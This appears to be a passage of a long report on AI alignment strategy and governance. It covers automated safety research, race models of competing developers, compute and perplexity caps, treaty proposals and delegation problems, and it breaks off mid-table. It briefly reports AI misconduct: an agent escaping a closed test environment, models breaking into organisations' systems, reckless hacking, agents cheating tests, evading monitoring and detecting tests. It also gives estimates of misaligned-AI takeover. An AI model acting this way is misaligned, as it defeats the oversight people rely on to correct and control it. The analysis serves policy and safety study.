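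Agents have also become good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem, though with so few problems the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The benchmark supplies the problems, so it doesn't measure the ability to pick interesting ones, which Sherburn counts as part of research taste.

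Models seem weaker at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for other researchers. The researchers could be wrong, so this measures agreement more than good judgement. But Hall and Myers found a similar weakness in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

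### Why a good AI researcher may not be enough

Boaz Barak doubted the plan for other reasons. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), he argued that companies would not have an AI capable of expert research before they put powerful agents to work. Because abilities improve unevenly and many companies compete, he expected agents to already be in positions where they could do great harm by the time such an AI was ready.

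He also expected safety, like computer security, to require many layers of protection that people would have to build and adopt, rather than a single brilliant idea. Experts knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has tampered with a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020. An AI researcher could have found the flaw sooner, but people would still have had to replace the software. Barak would therefore always devote a fixed, sufficiently high share of computing power to safety, instead of waiting for an AI researcher to catch up on the safety work.

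His first argument has held up well. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in the same year that other Claude models were learning to repair alignment faults. His second argument is weaker than it looked, because if safety consists of many modest improvements, the work may suit AI systems that can try hundreds of ideas at $4 an hour. He is still right that someone has to put the improvements into use.

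### Who has to judge

AI agents are making some of scientists' questions easier to answer. They can already look for the training data that reduces flattery, check whether a repair works on a larger model, or help prove a theorem about an idealised learner. They can't run the experiment that matters most to Soares, which is to see what a system does when nobody can stop it. Working out whether weaker evidence can replace that experiment is conceptual research. If the other research gets easier, this conceptual work is more likely to be what limits progress, so automation strengthens that part of the scientific view.

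For engineers, the scarce skill becomes designing tests that agents can't cheat and that measure what people care about, rather than inventing repairs. Chen and colleagues point out that when a fault is too new or rare to have a test, their agents have nothing to improve. Claude Mythos 5's recklessness in hacking exercises was such a fault until Anthropic recreated the situation as a test.

Somebody also has to decide when the evidence is good enough to trust the next system. A company could have its own model do the research, review it and draft the verdict, but the company would gain from a favourable verdict, and the model would have the same blind spots as a reviewer that it had as a researcher. People outside the company, using different models, would be better placed to object, provided they had the authority to delay a release. Carlsmith warns that even a trustworthy AI researcher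 could fail for lack of time or computing power. The people who control both may be in a hurry. OpenAI publicly promised its team of human researchers a fifth of the company's computing power, but according to Leike the team still sometimes ran short.

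## How competition can leave known safeguards unused

The first political argument about alignment is that competition can keep developers from using safeguards they already know about. Suppose every developer learns of a method that would make its models much safer. The method protects nobody until developers use it, and a developer that uses it may lose business to one that doesn't. Inventing more safeguards wouldn't solve this problem.

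Careful developers are at a disadvantage because they bear the alignment tax, which is the extra expense, delay and lost usefulness that can come with making a system safe. For example, a monitor that checks everything an AI agent does might add 5% to running costs, delay the release by a month while staff adjust it, and block some harmless actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a model for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Road haulage firms face a similar problem. Hauliers know that tired drivers are more likely to crash, but a firm that lets its drivers sleep will deliver later than one that doesn't.

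### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

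Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader picks safety *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − Δ. By going just below, it gets a payoff of almost *s* − Δ, the chance that its own system is safe. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's system is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The follower therefore gains by undercutting when

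*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

If the leader's safety level starts above Δ/*e*, the follower undercuts it and the leader cuts precautions to get back in front. This repeats until the leader's safety level falls to Δ/*e*. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the follower never gains by undercutting, and the leader can take every precaution. The leader's safety level is therefore the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*, as Armstrong and colleagues also find.

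With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but winning that way would be worth no more to it than losing, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If enmity is only 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 1 and there is no disaster. The two cases differ only in how much the teams mind losing, since their skills and safety methods are the same in both.

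Much therefore depends on how large *e* realistically is. If a disaster would kill everyone and losing would only reduce a company's profits, *e* should be tiny, and even a small lead would let the leading company take full precautions. Enmity could be much higher between governments that each expect the other to use AI to dominate them. It could also be high, in effect, for a company that would go bankrupt if it lost, or whose managers don't really believe the disaster could happen.

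### More teams and more information

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also cover races with more teams and teams that know less. The table gives their results for an enmity of 0.5, with each team's capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
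| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, for instance, adding teams tends to bring the best two closer together, and a team with a small lead can take few precautions without losing it. More teams don't add danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

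Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether cutting corners would change the result. In the table, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, but at the highest enmity knowing only their own is at least as safe.

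This argument for secrecy probably doesn't carry over to real companies, because the teams in the model choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. When the firms can hide their newest models, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This second model is the better guide, since AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely. But openness doesn't always help: in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), when firms only partly trust each other, learning of a rival's decisions sooner may lead them to wait for the rival to stop first.

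### When slowing down pays

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also gives conditions under which firms that care only about profit would hold back. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk *λ* of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. If *λ* is the same however far ahead the leader gets, there are three possibilities:

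- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain restraint, because either would gain by racing.
- If *λ* is between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and restraint can both last, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint can last but all-out racing can't, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

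If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a risk of 0.6 falls between them. If safety research speeds up until *g* is 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the same risk is high enough to rule out all-out racing. With faster safety research, a firm gives up less by holding back because it doesn't have to wait as long.

The heads of two leading companies have described something like the middle case. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. If they meant it, a lack of trust between competitors keeps them from pausing as much as greed does.

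Other models are less encouraging. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting, and players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing benefits the racer at all, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) The models' results differ because they are based on different assumptions about how much the winner gains and whether a rival would respond to restraint, and nobody has measured either.

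### When safer technology leads to more risk

Safety research can also increase risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, describes risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. Suppose a government can deploy a modest system with a 2% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% chance, and chooses the modest one. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 10%. The government decides this risk is acceptable and deploys the powerful system, so the risk people face rises from 2% to 10%. If researchers had cut the risk to 1%, deploying the powerful system would have made people safer.

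Safer technology can increase the danger mainly when competitors are still avoiding the riskiest systems, because it may encourage them to start using those systems. If they already use them, they have no riskier option to switch to, so safer technology reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race isn't always the most dangerous. When enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable but still behind, it may take more risk to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

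### How much a race could matter

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how long three companies would take to get from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and how likely a catastrophe would be. If the companies race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common speed limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

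Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until the companies raced at that speed, so these figures aren't forecasts. The comparisons between policies are more informative. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. In Gan's model, the companies need time for safety knowledge to build up before they reach the most dangerous systems. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

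In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Evidence about how people behave in such races is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict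 their choices either.

After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Being behind also seemed to encourage it, though less consistently. These patterns still need to be tested in a new experiment, and each player in this game risked only their own loss. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that stronger warnings about the danger would be enough to slow a race.

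### The pressure on companies

AI companies have made commitments that make delay expensive. Anthropic had to disclose its obligations because it plans to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they total $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion, or nearly $6 billion a month, due in the year from the end of September 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers can leave at any time.

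A month's delay wouldn't waste all of that money, because existing models would still bring in revenue. Some of the commitments also aren't firm. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), which used a slightly earlier version of the filing, found that $213.8 billion came with conditions or rights to cancel. Even so, a company with bills this large has a strong reason to keep its models competitive.

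There are some documented cases of shorter or weaker safety work, though pressure to hurry doesn't prove that a company has cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That may be true, so the shorter time alone doesn't show that the tests were worse. The same month, OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. Even with those conditions, the rule made OpenAI's precautions depend partly on a less careful rival, much as in the race model.

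### Reasons to be careful anyway

Competition can also reward safety. Businesses don't want an agent that deletes their files or lies about finishing a job. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of rival travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In its model, competition generally leads such firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The company that supplies the underlying model may spend too little, because it doesn't collect all the benefit.

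Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to an early focus on business customers. That fits Tsoy's account, although businesses may have chosen Claude because it was good at programming. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency loses customers when its chatbot gives bad advice, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would hurt everyone and that nobody would trace to the agency.

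*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may release too early to gain an advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. Companies also sometimes limit a product. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would release its Astra model widely but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both had to convince investors that they were growing while assuring governments that their models were safe.

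Anthropic and OpenAI gave the clearest recent example of restraint by rivals in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). They disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

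This shows that fierce competitors can cooperate to withhold dangerous knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that they would give up a lead. Neither company had to give up a product to keep the methods secret, and both rely on the same internet, so we would expect restraint here even under the race model. The companies also said that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which is much the same argument people make against slowing AI development in general.

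### What research could change

Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, all of which can punish a careless company. It has one prize and one all-or-nothing disaster, so nobody learns from a smaller accident. The teams can't negotiate, and they don't count the harm to anyone outside the race. They also know exactly how safe their systems are, which no AI company does. A company that overestimates how safe its systems are will take more risk than it means to, and better science could correct that mistake.

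Engineers can lower the alignment tax. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by *t* units instead of one. By the same calculation as before, the follower now undercuts only if *s* is greater than Δ/(*te*). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving *t* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. A safeguard that removes most of a danger without putting a company far behind may therefore protect more people than a perfect one that delays a release by three months. Companies also have a reason to share such safeguards with competitors, since a leader can take more precautions without losing its lead when its rivals aren't skipping theirs.

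Lowering the tax that safeguards impose helps less when the race is close. If the lead is only 0.01 and enmity is still 0.5, the tax would have to fall by 98% before the leader could take every precaution. Engineers might achieve that for one monitor, but they are very unlikely to do so for months of testing. Rivals that close would also need less enmity, or an agreement each could trust the other to keep.

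## Agreements to limit AI and the knowledge they need

An agreement that rivals can trust has to specify what each of them may not do, how to measure compliance, who checks it, what happens to anyone who cheats, and when the restriction ends. For example, ten boat owners who are overfishing a lake could agree to land no more than twenty kilos each a day, pay a warden to weigh every catch, suspend the licence of anyone who exceeds the limit, and end the limit once a survey finds enough fish. They already know how to do all this and lack only the will. AI developers would have to settle the same points, but nobody yet knows how to settle some of them.

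| Part of the agreement | On the lake | For AI | What is mainly missing for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Fish landed each day | Computing power, capability, or the speed at which AI improves AI | Understanding of which of these brings the danger |
| How people measure it | Scales | Counts of chips, or tests of models | Technique for chips, understanding for capability |
| Who checks | The warden | Inspectors, or outside evaluators inside each company | Will |
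| What follows a breach | A suspended licence | Fines, loss of chips, sanctions between states | Will |
| What ends it | A survey of the fish | Evidence that a stronger system would be safe | Understanding |

Companies could start the checking now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress so that work on risk could keep up. He wants companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police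 themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow.

### The case for stopping

An agreement to stop building advanced AI systems requires less scientific knowledge than any agreement that allows some of them, because inspectors only have to find out whether someone is building one, not judge whether it is safe.

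The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, came to this position after about two decades of technical research. For most of that time its staff worked on the mathematics of how a machine could reason and pursue goals reliably. In 2020 MIRI began to move away from its main line of research, which had made too little progress. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, but the public reaction to ChatGPT had made government action look more likely. In 2023 they adopted three objectives, listing an international halt first, public communication second and research third.

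MIRI still thinks the underlying problem is scientific. It went into politics to gain time, and it wants the halt to last until people understand these systems far better.

MIRI carried this position into 2026. Four of its researchers had set out the treaty it wants in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition on these terms:

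- Nobody may use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> on its post-training. Developers may do smaller runs, but above 10<sup>22</sup> operations inspectors watch them.
- Owners must declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and keep it where inspectors can monitor it.
- Researchers may not do work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.
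- Members may respond to a breach with sanctions and, in the last resort, by disabling the site.
- The halt lasts until development can go ahead without risking catastrophe. In the meantime people can keep using existing AI that is safe.

These limits are low. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, twenty times the maximum. Research is banned because better methods get more out of the same computing power. If training became three times as efficient every year, a run at the legal maximum would be 27 times as effective after three years, which is enough to match GPT-4.

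Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, found a related weakness in planned laws. Governments were largely assuming that capability comes from ever larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. MIRI's separate cap on post-training partly addresses this, but a limit set in operations will always need revising as methods change.

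MIRI's researchers think their terms would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted them in 2025, but they accept that the political will did not exist. Political will is therefore the limiting factor for a halt, at least until someone proposes ending the halt.

### Limits that loosen in stages

Developers would give up less under graduated limits, so more of them might agree. People would keep getting new benefits from AI, and researchers could study each generation of systems before anyone built the next. This will appeal to those who see alignment as mainly an engineering problem, since it allows time for testing and repair.

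In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits of this kind. Companies would agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. They want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and reported that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

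Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI didn't name the first limit, say who would check compliance, or propose a consequence for breaking the rules. It did suggest perplexity as a yardstick, an idea that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward eight days earlier.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower scores are better. A score of 8 means the model's predictions of the next token are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

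Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity tracks the main source of progress, because most other techniques use intelligence that pretraining has already produced. Lorica (2026) says in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. OpenAI published its own scores even though they showed competitors more clearly where it stood.

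Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in return, but argued that a limit based on this measure would have three drawbacks.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable. In Kaplan's comparisons, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 on a combined index of capability to GPT-4o's 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed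 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A 2023 agreement not to improve on GPT-4's perplexity would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but permitted most of the other progress that OpenAI made up to late 2025.

Developers could also game the measure by making the score worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to ordinary text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to train a model to put half of its probability, at every step, on a token that never occurs. That would double its perplexity, and the developer could undo the damage by deleting the token. Auditors could catch such tricks if they read the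 training code and data, and perhaps retrained the model a little to bring out hidden abilities. They would have more trouble with a company that changed its training method for a good reason and worsened its score as a result.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that the limit could make AI less safe. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he and Hubinger think carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

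Larsen and colleagues accept most of this and still support the limit. They think people would notice flagrant cheating and could amend the standard, and they see a gap in a rule as a reason to add another rule. But they also think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a cap on perplexity would come too late to prevent the step both companies worry about most, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human control.

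Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger, but two rival companies would find it harder to measure them the same way and believe each other's results.

### How an agreement can wait for an experiment

OpenAI and Anthropic both want shared limits, but within two weeks of Pachocki's proposal their chief scientists were disagreeing about what to limit. They differed on how much each stage of training contributes to a model's capability and to the danger, and more goodwill wouldn't settle that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Without such predictions, developers could measure a model's score precisely and still not know which score is dangerous.

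Such uncertainty also lets companies argue for limits that suit them. A company that is especially good at reinforcement learning has a reason to prefer a cap on pretraining, and its rivals can't prove it wrong while the science is unsettled.

Some rules, such as waiting periods, don't require a theory of capability. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new model help improve the next one, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Someone still has to define when a model is finished and what counts as helping. It is also unclear what staff would find during the wait, since Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

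Waiting periods and caps don't settle when a developer may go further. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares imagines that governments have halted AI development and must decide who can resume. One company points out that its model rarely says anything offensive. Another has tests in which its model can't yet deceive people, and a third plans to have AI systems report on each other. Soares thinks officials basically couldn't tell which of these plans, if any, would work.

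It may be that none of the applicants knows enough, but no applicant has a reason to say so. Those who most want to go ahead have money and status, and an official who can't name the missing knowledge will find it awkward to keep refusing everyone. Soares thinks the officials' job would be difficult but possible in a mature science. Several teams that had already shown they could predict a network's strange faults would offer competing theories, and officials could follow whatever the experts agreed on.

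Governments have acted on incomplete theories before. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Researchers were still arguing about its cause in September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main gases by the end of the century and to review the science regularly. By 1990 the evidence was much stronger, and they replaced the cut with a complete phase-out.

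The Montreal case is a good precedent for a cap or a halt. Governments could see that making less of the gas was safer without fully understanding the Antarctic atmosphere, and officials could count tonnes of it as inspectors might count chips. But governments never had to decide which producer had invented a harmless chlorofluorocarbon. The Montreal case therefore offers little help to Soares's officials, who would have to make that kind of decision about AI.

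Medicine is a closer comparison, because regulators license some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, including some anaesthetics. They can rely on trials because the patients in a trial resemble those who will take the drug later, and because a drug can't detect that it is being tested. A capable AI system may face conditions in use that differ from those in its tests, and it may recognise when it is being tested. Soares's obstacle is therefore serious for the last part of an agreement but much less serious for the rest. It can still delay the start of an agreement, since governments and companies will hesitate to sign a restriction when nobody can tell them what would end it.

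### What political will might buy

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, estimates that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if there were political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety work, according to Transformer.

His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) applies the 7% to a world with a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race, allows something like ten years of slower progress, and comes with massive spending on safety and security. Greenblatt considered this unlikely. He put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 45% in the case he thought most likely, where the leading company doesn't take misalignment very seriously in practice and at most a few dozen staff work on it in earnest. He put it at about 20% if the leading company were willing to use a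 lead of some months to work on safety, without much help from government.

These estimates are one researcher's judgements and can't be checked against a record of past takeovers, but their pattern is still informative. On Greenblatt's figures, a change of attitude at one company lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, and the treaty and everything that comes with it lower it by another 13. Politics doesn't account for the whole reduction, because the best case combines extra time with safety research. The estimate for that case doesn't apply to a ten-year pause without the research, or to the same research done in a few months.

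Seven per cent is also high by the standards of other industries. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match what people accept from nuclear reactors. A 7% risk is 70,000 times higher than a one-in-a-million standard would allow. Greenblatt says the risk would probably be lower if the world tried very hard.

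### The case against restraint

Delay has victims too. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The size of this cost can be compared with the risk. Suppose faster AI would save 10 million lives a year. A year's delay would then cost 10 million lives, out of about 8 billion people alive. Counting only those people, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than

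10 million / 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points.

A ten-year halt would have to reduce the danger by 1.25 points to be worthwhile. Anyone who accepts even a small part of Greenblatt's 38-point fall should therefore favor a halt, but someone who thinks the danger is tiny, or that a halt would only postpone it, should not. The calculation also assumes that existing models couldn't already save many of the lives that more advanced ones would. That is doubtful, and both MIRI and OpenAI would let people keep using existing models.

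Limits on AI can also protect whoever is ahead when the limits begin. Altman and Brockman argue that competition helps prevent concentrated power. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman has warned both against losing control of AI and against leaving it in a few hands. If two companies wrote the rules and held the only licences, the rules might keep everyone else out. Karpf would take the decision away from the companies rather than let the race continue unrestricted, and Amodei has since proposed legislation. A race also does little to prevent concentrated power if the winner gets a superintelligence.

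The risk that a country will defect is harder to address. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He would instead slow down, seek a safety agreement with China, and keep restricting its access to advanced chips. The United States and China have taken a first step by setting up a hotline for AI incidents. Restricting chips may preserve a lead that lets American companies be more cautious, as the race model suggests, but it also gives China a reason to distrust the offer of an agreement. MIRI would include both countries from the start and rely on inspection instead of trust.

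Chips and large training sites are easier to inspect than training methods. Only a few factories can make the specialised chips, and a site large enough to train a leading model is hard to conceal, but a new training method can be written down in a notebook. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a cap would keep discovering methods they weren't allowed to use. Someone could leak or steal these methods, and a company that left the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues argue that this build-up does net harm only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the earlier delay, and that governments could lift a cap gradually. They would also restrict research into better pretraining methods, although that is the hardest part to inspect.

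A halt therefore becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts, because each improvement that escapes the ban reduces the number of chips someone would need to break it. Ten years might be enough for researchers to learn to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. If they didn't, officials would be no better able to choose between the same licence applicants, and more people would be able to build a system without a licence.

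## Whose aims count, and why safe parts may not make a safe society

The second political argument is that alignment depends mainly on how people deal with disagreement about AI systems' aims and with the systems' combined effects. Even if rivals keep their agreement, inspectors can tell a safe system from a dangerous one, and every developer uses every safeguard it knows about, someone still has to decide what the systems should do. Millions of AI systems will also share a society with people and with each other, and systems that are harmless separately may do damage together.

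### A program that sends out patrols

LaCroix treats alignment as a problem of delegation and applies the idea to software that directs police patrols. The police want less crime, but nobody can count unreported crimes. The program therefore learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where officers have patrolled.

Suppose the north and south of a town each have ten crimes a week. By chance, the north starts with 12 crimes on record and the south with 10. Each week the program sends the town's only patrol to whichever side has more recorded crime, and the patrol records all ten crimes there. After ten weeks the north has 112 crimes on record and the south still has 10. The program has followed its instructions, and every record is true. Großmann cites a 2018 mathematical study that found this kind of feedback can keep reinforcing itself even when the police record crime accurately wherever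 they go.

LaCroix sorts such problems along three axes.

| Axis | What can go wrong | In the patrol example |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The goal written into the system differs from the real one | Recorded crime stands in for crime |
| Information | People can't check what the system is doing | Residents can't inspect the program, and the police can't see crime where they don't patrol |
| Principals | The people whose interests are at stake want different things | The police want efficient patrols, and people in the north want officers to stop searching them without cause |

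Fixing the problem on one axis may leave the others unchanged. If the town surveyed victims instead of counting arrests, the program would have a better measure of crime, but people in the north would still have no say in how the police treat them.

The information axis comes from the economics of contracts. A client who hires a builder may not know beforehand that he can't lay bricks, may not see what he puts behind the plaster, and may be unable to prove in court that a wall is bad even when she knows it is. Developers have the same difficulties with a model. They can't fully tell what it can do before they use it, can't see all of its reasons for acting, and may struggle to prove to an outsider that it behaved well.

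LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread into more parts of life and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because, unlike a general chatbot, it had one precise task and directly affected few people. Anthropic's audits are some evidence against the claim about generality, since its models followed the company's intentions better during 2025 while they became more general. LaCroix's prediction is more convincing about disagreement, because the more people use a model, the more of them will want opposite things from it.

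### When a majority always wants something else

Developers often train chatbots by rewarding the answers that people prefer on average. This is less democratic than it sounds, because averaging hides differences in what people prefer, and sometimes the group as a whole has no preferred answer.

A company might ask three people how its chatbot should respond when a user asks whether assisted dying is wrong. The chatbot could set out both sides, give an opinion, or decline to answer.

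| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
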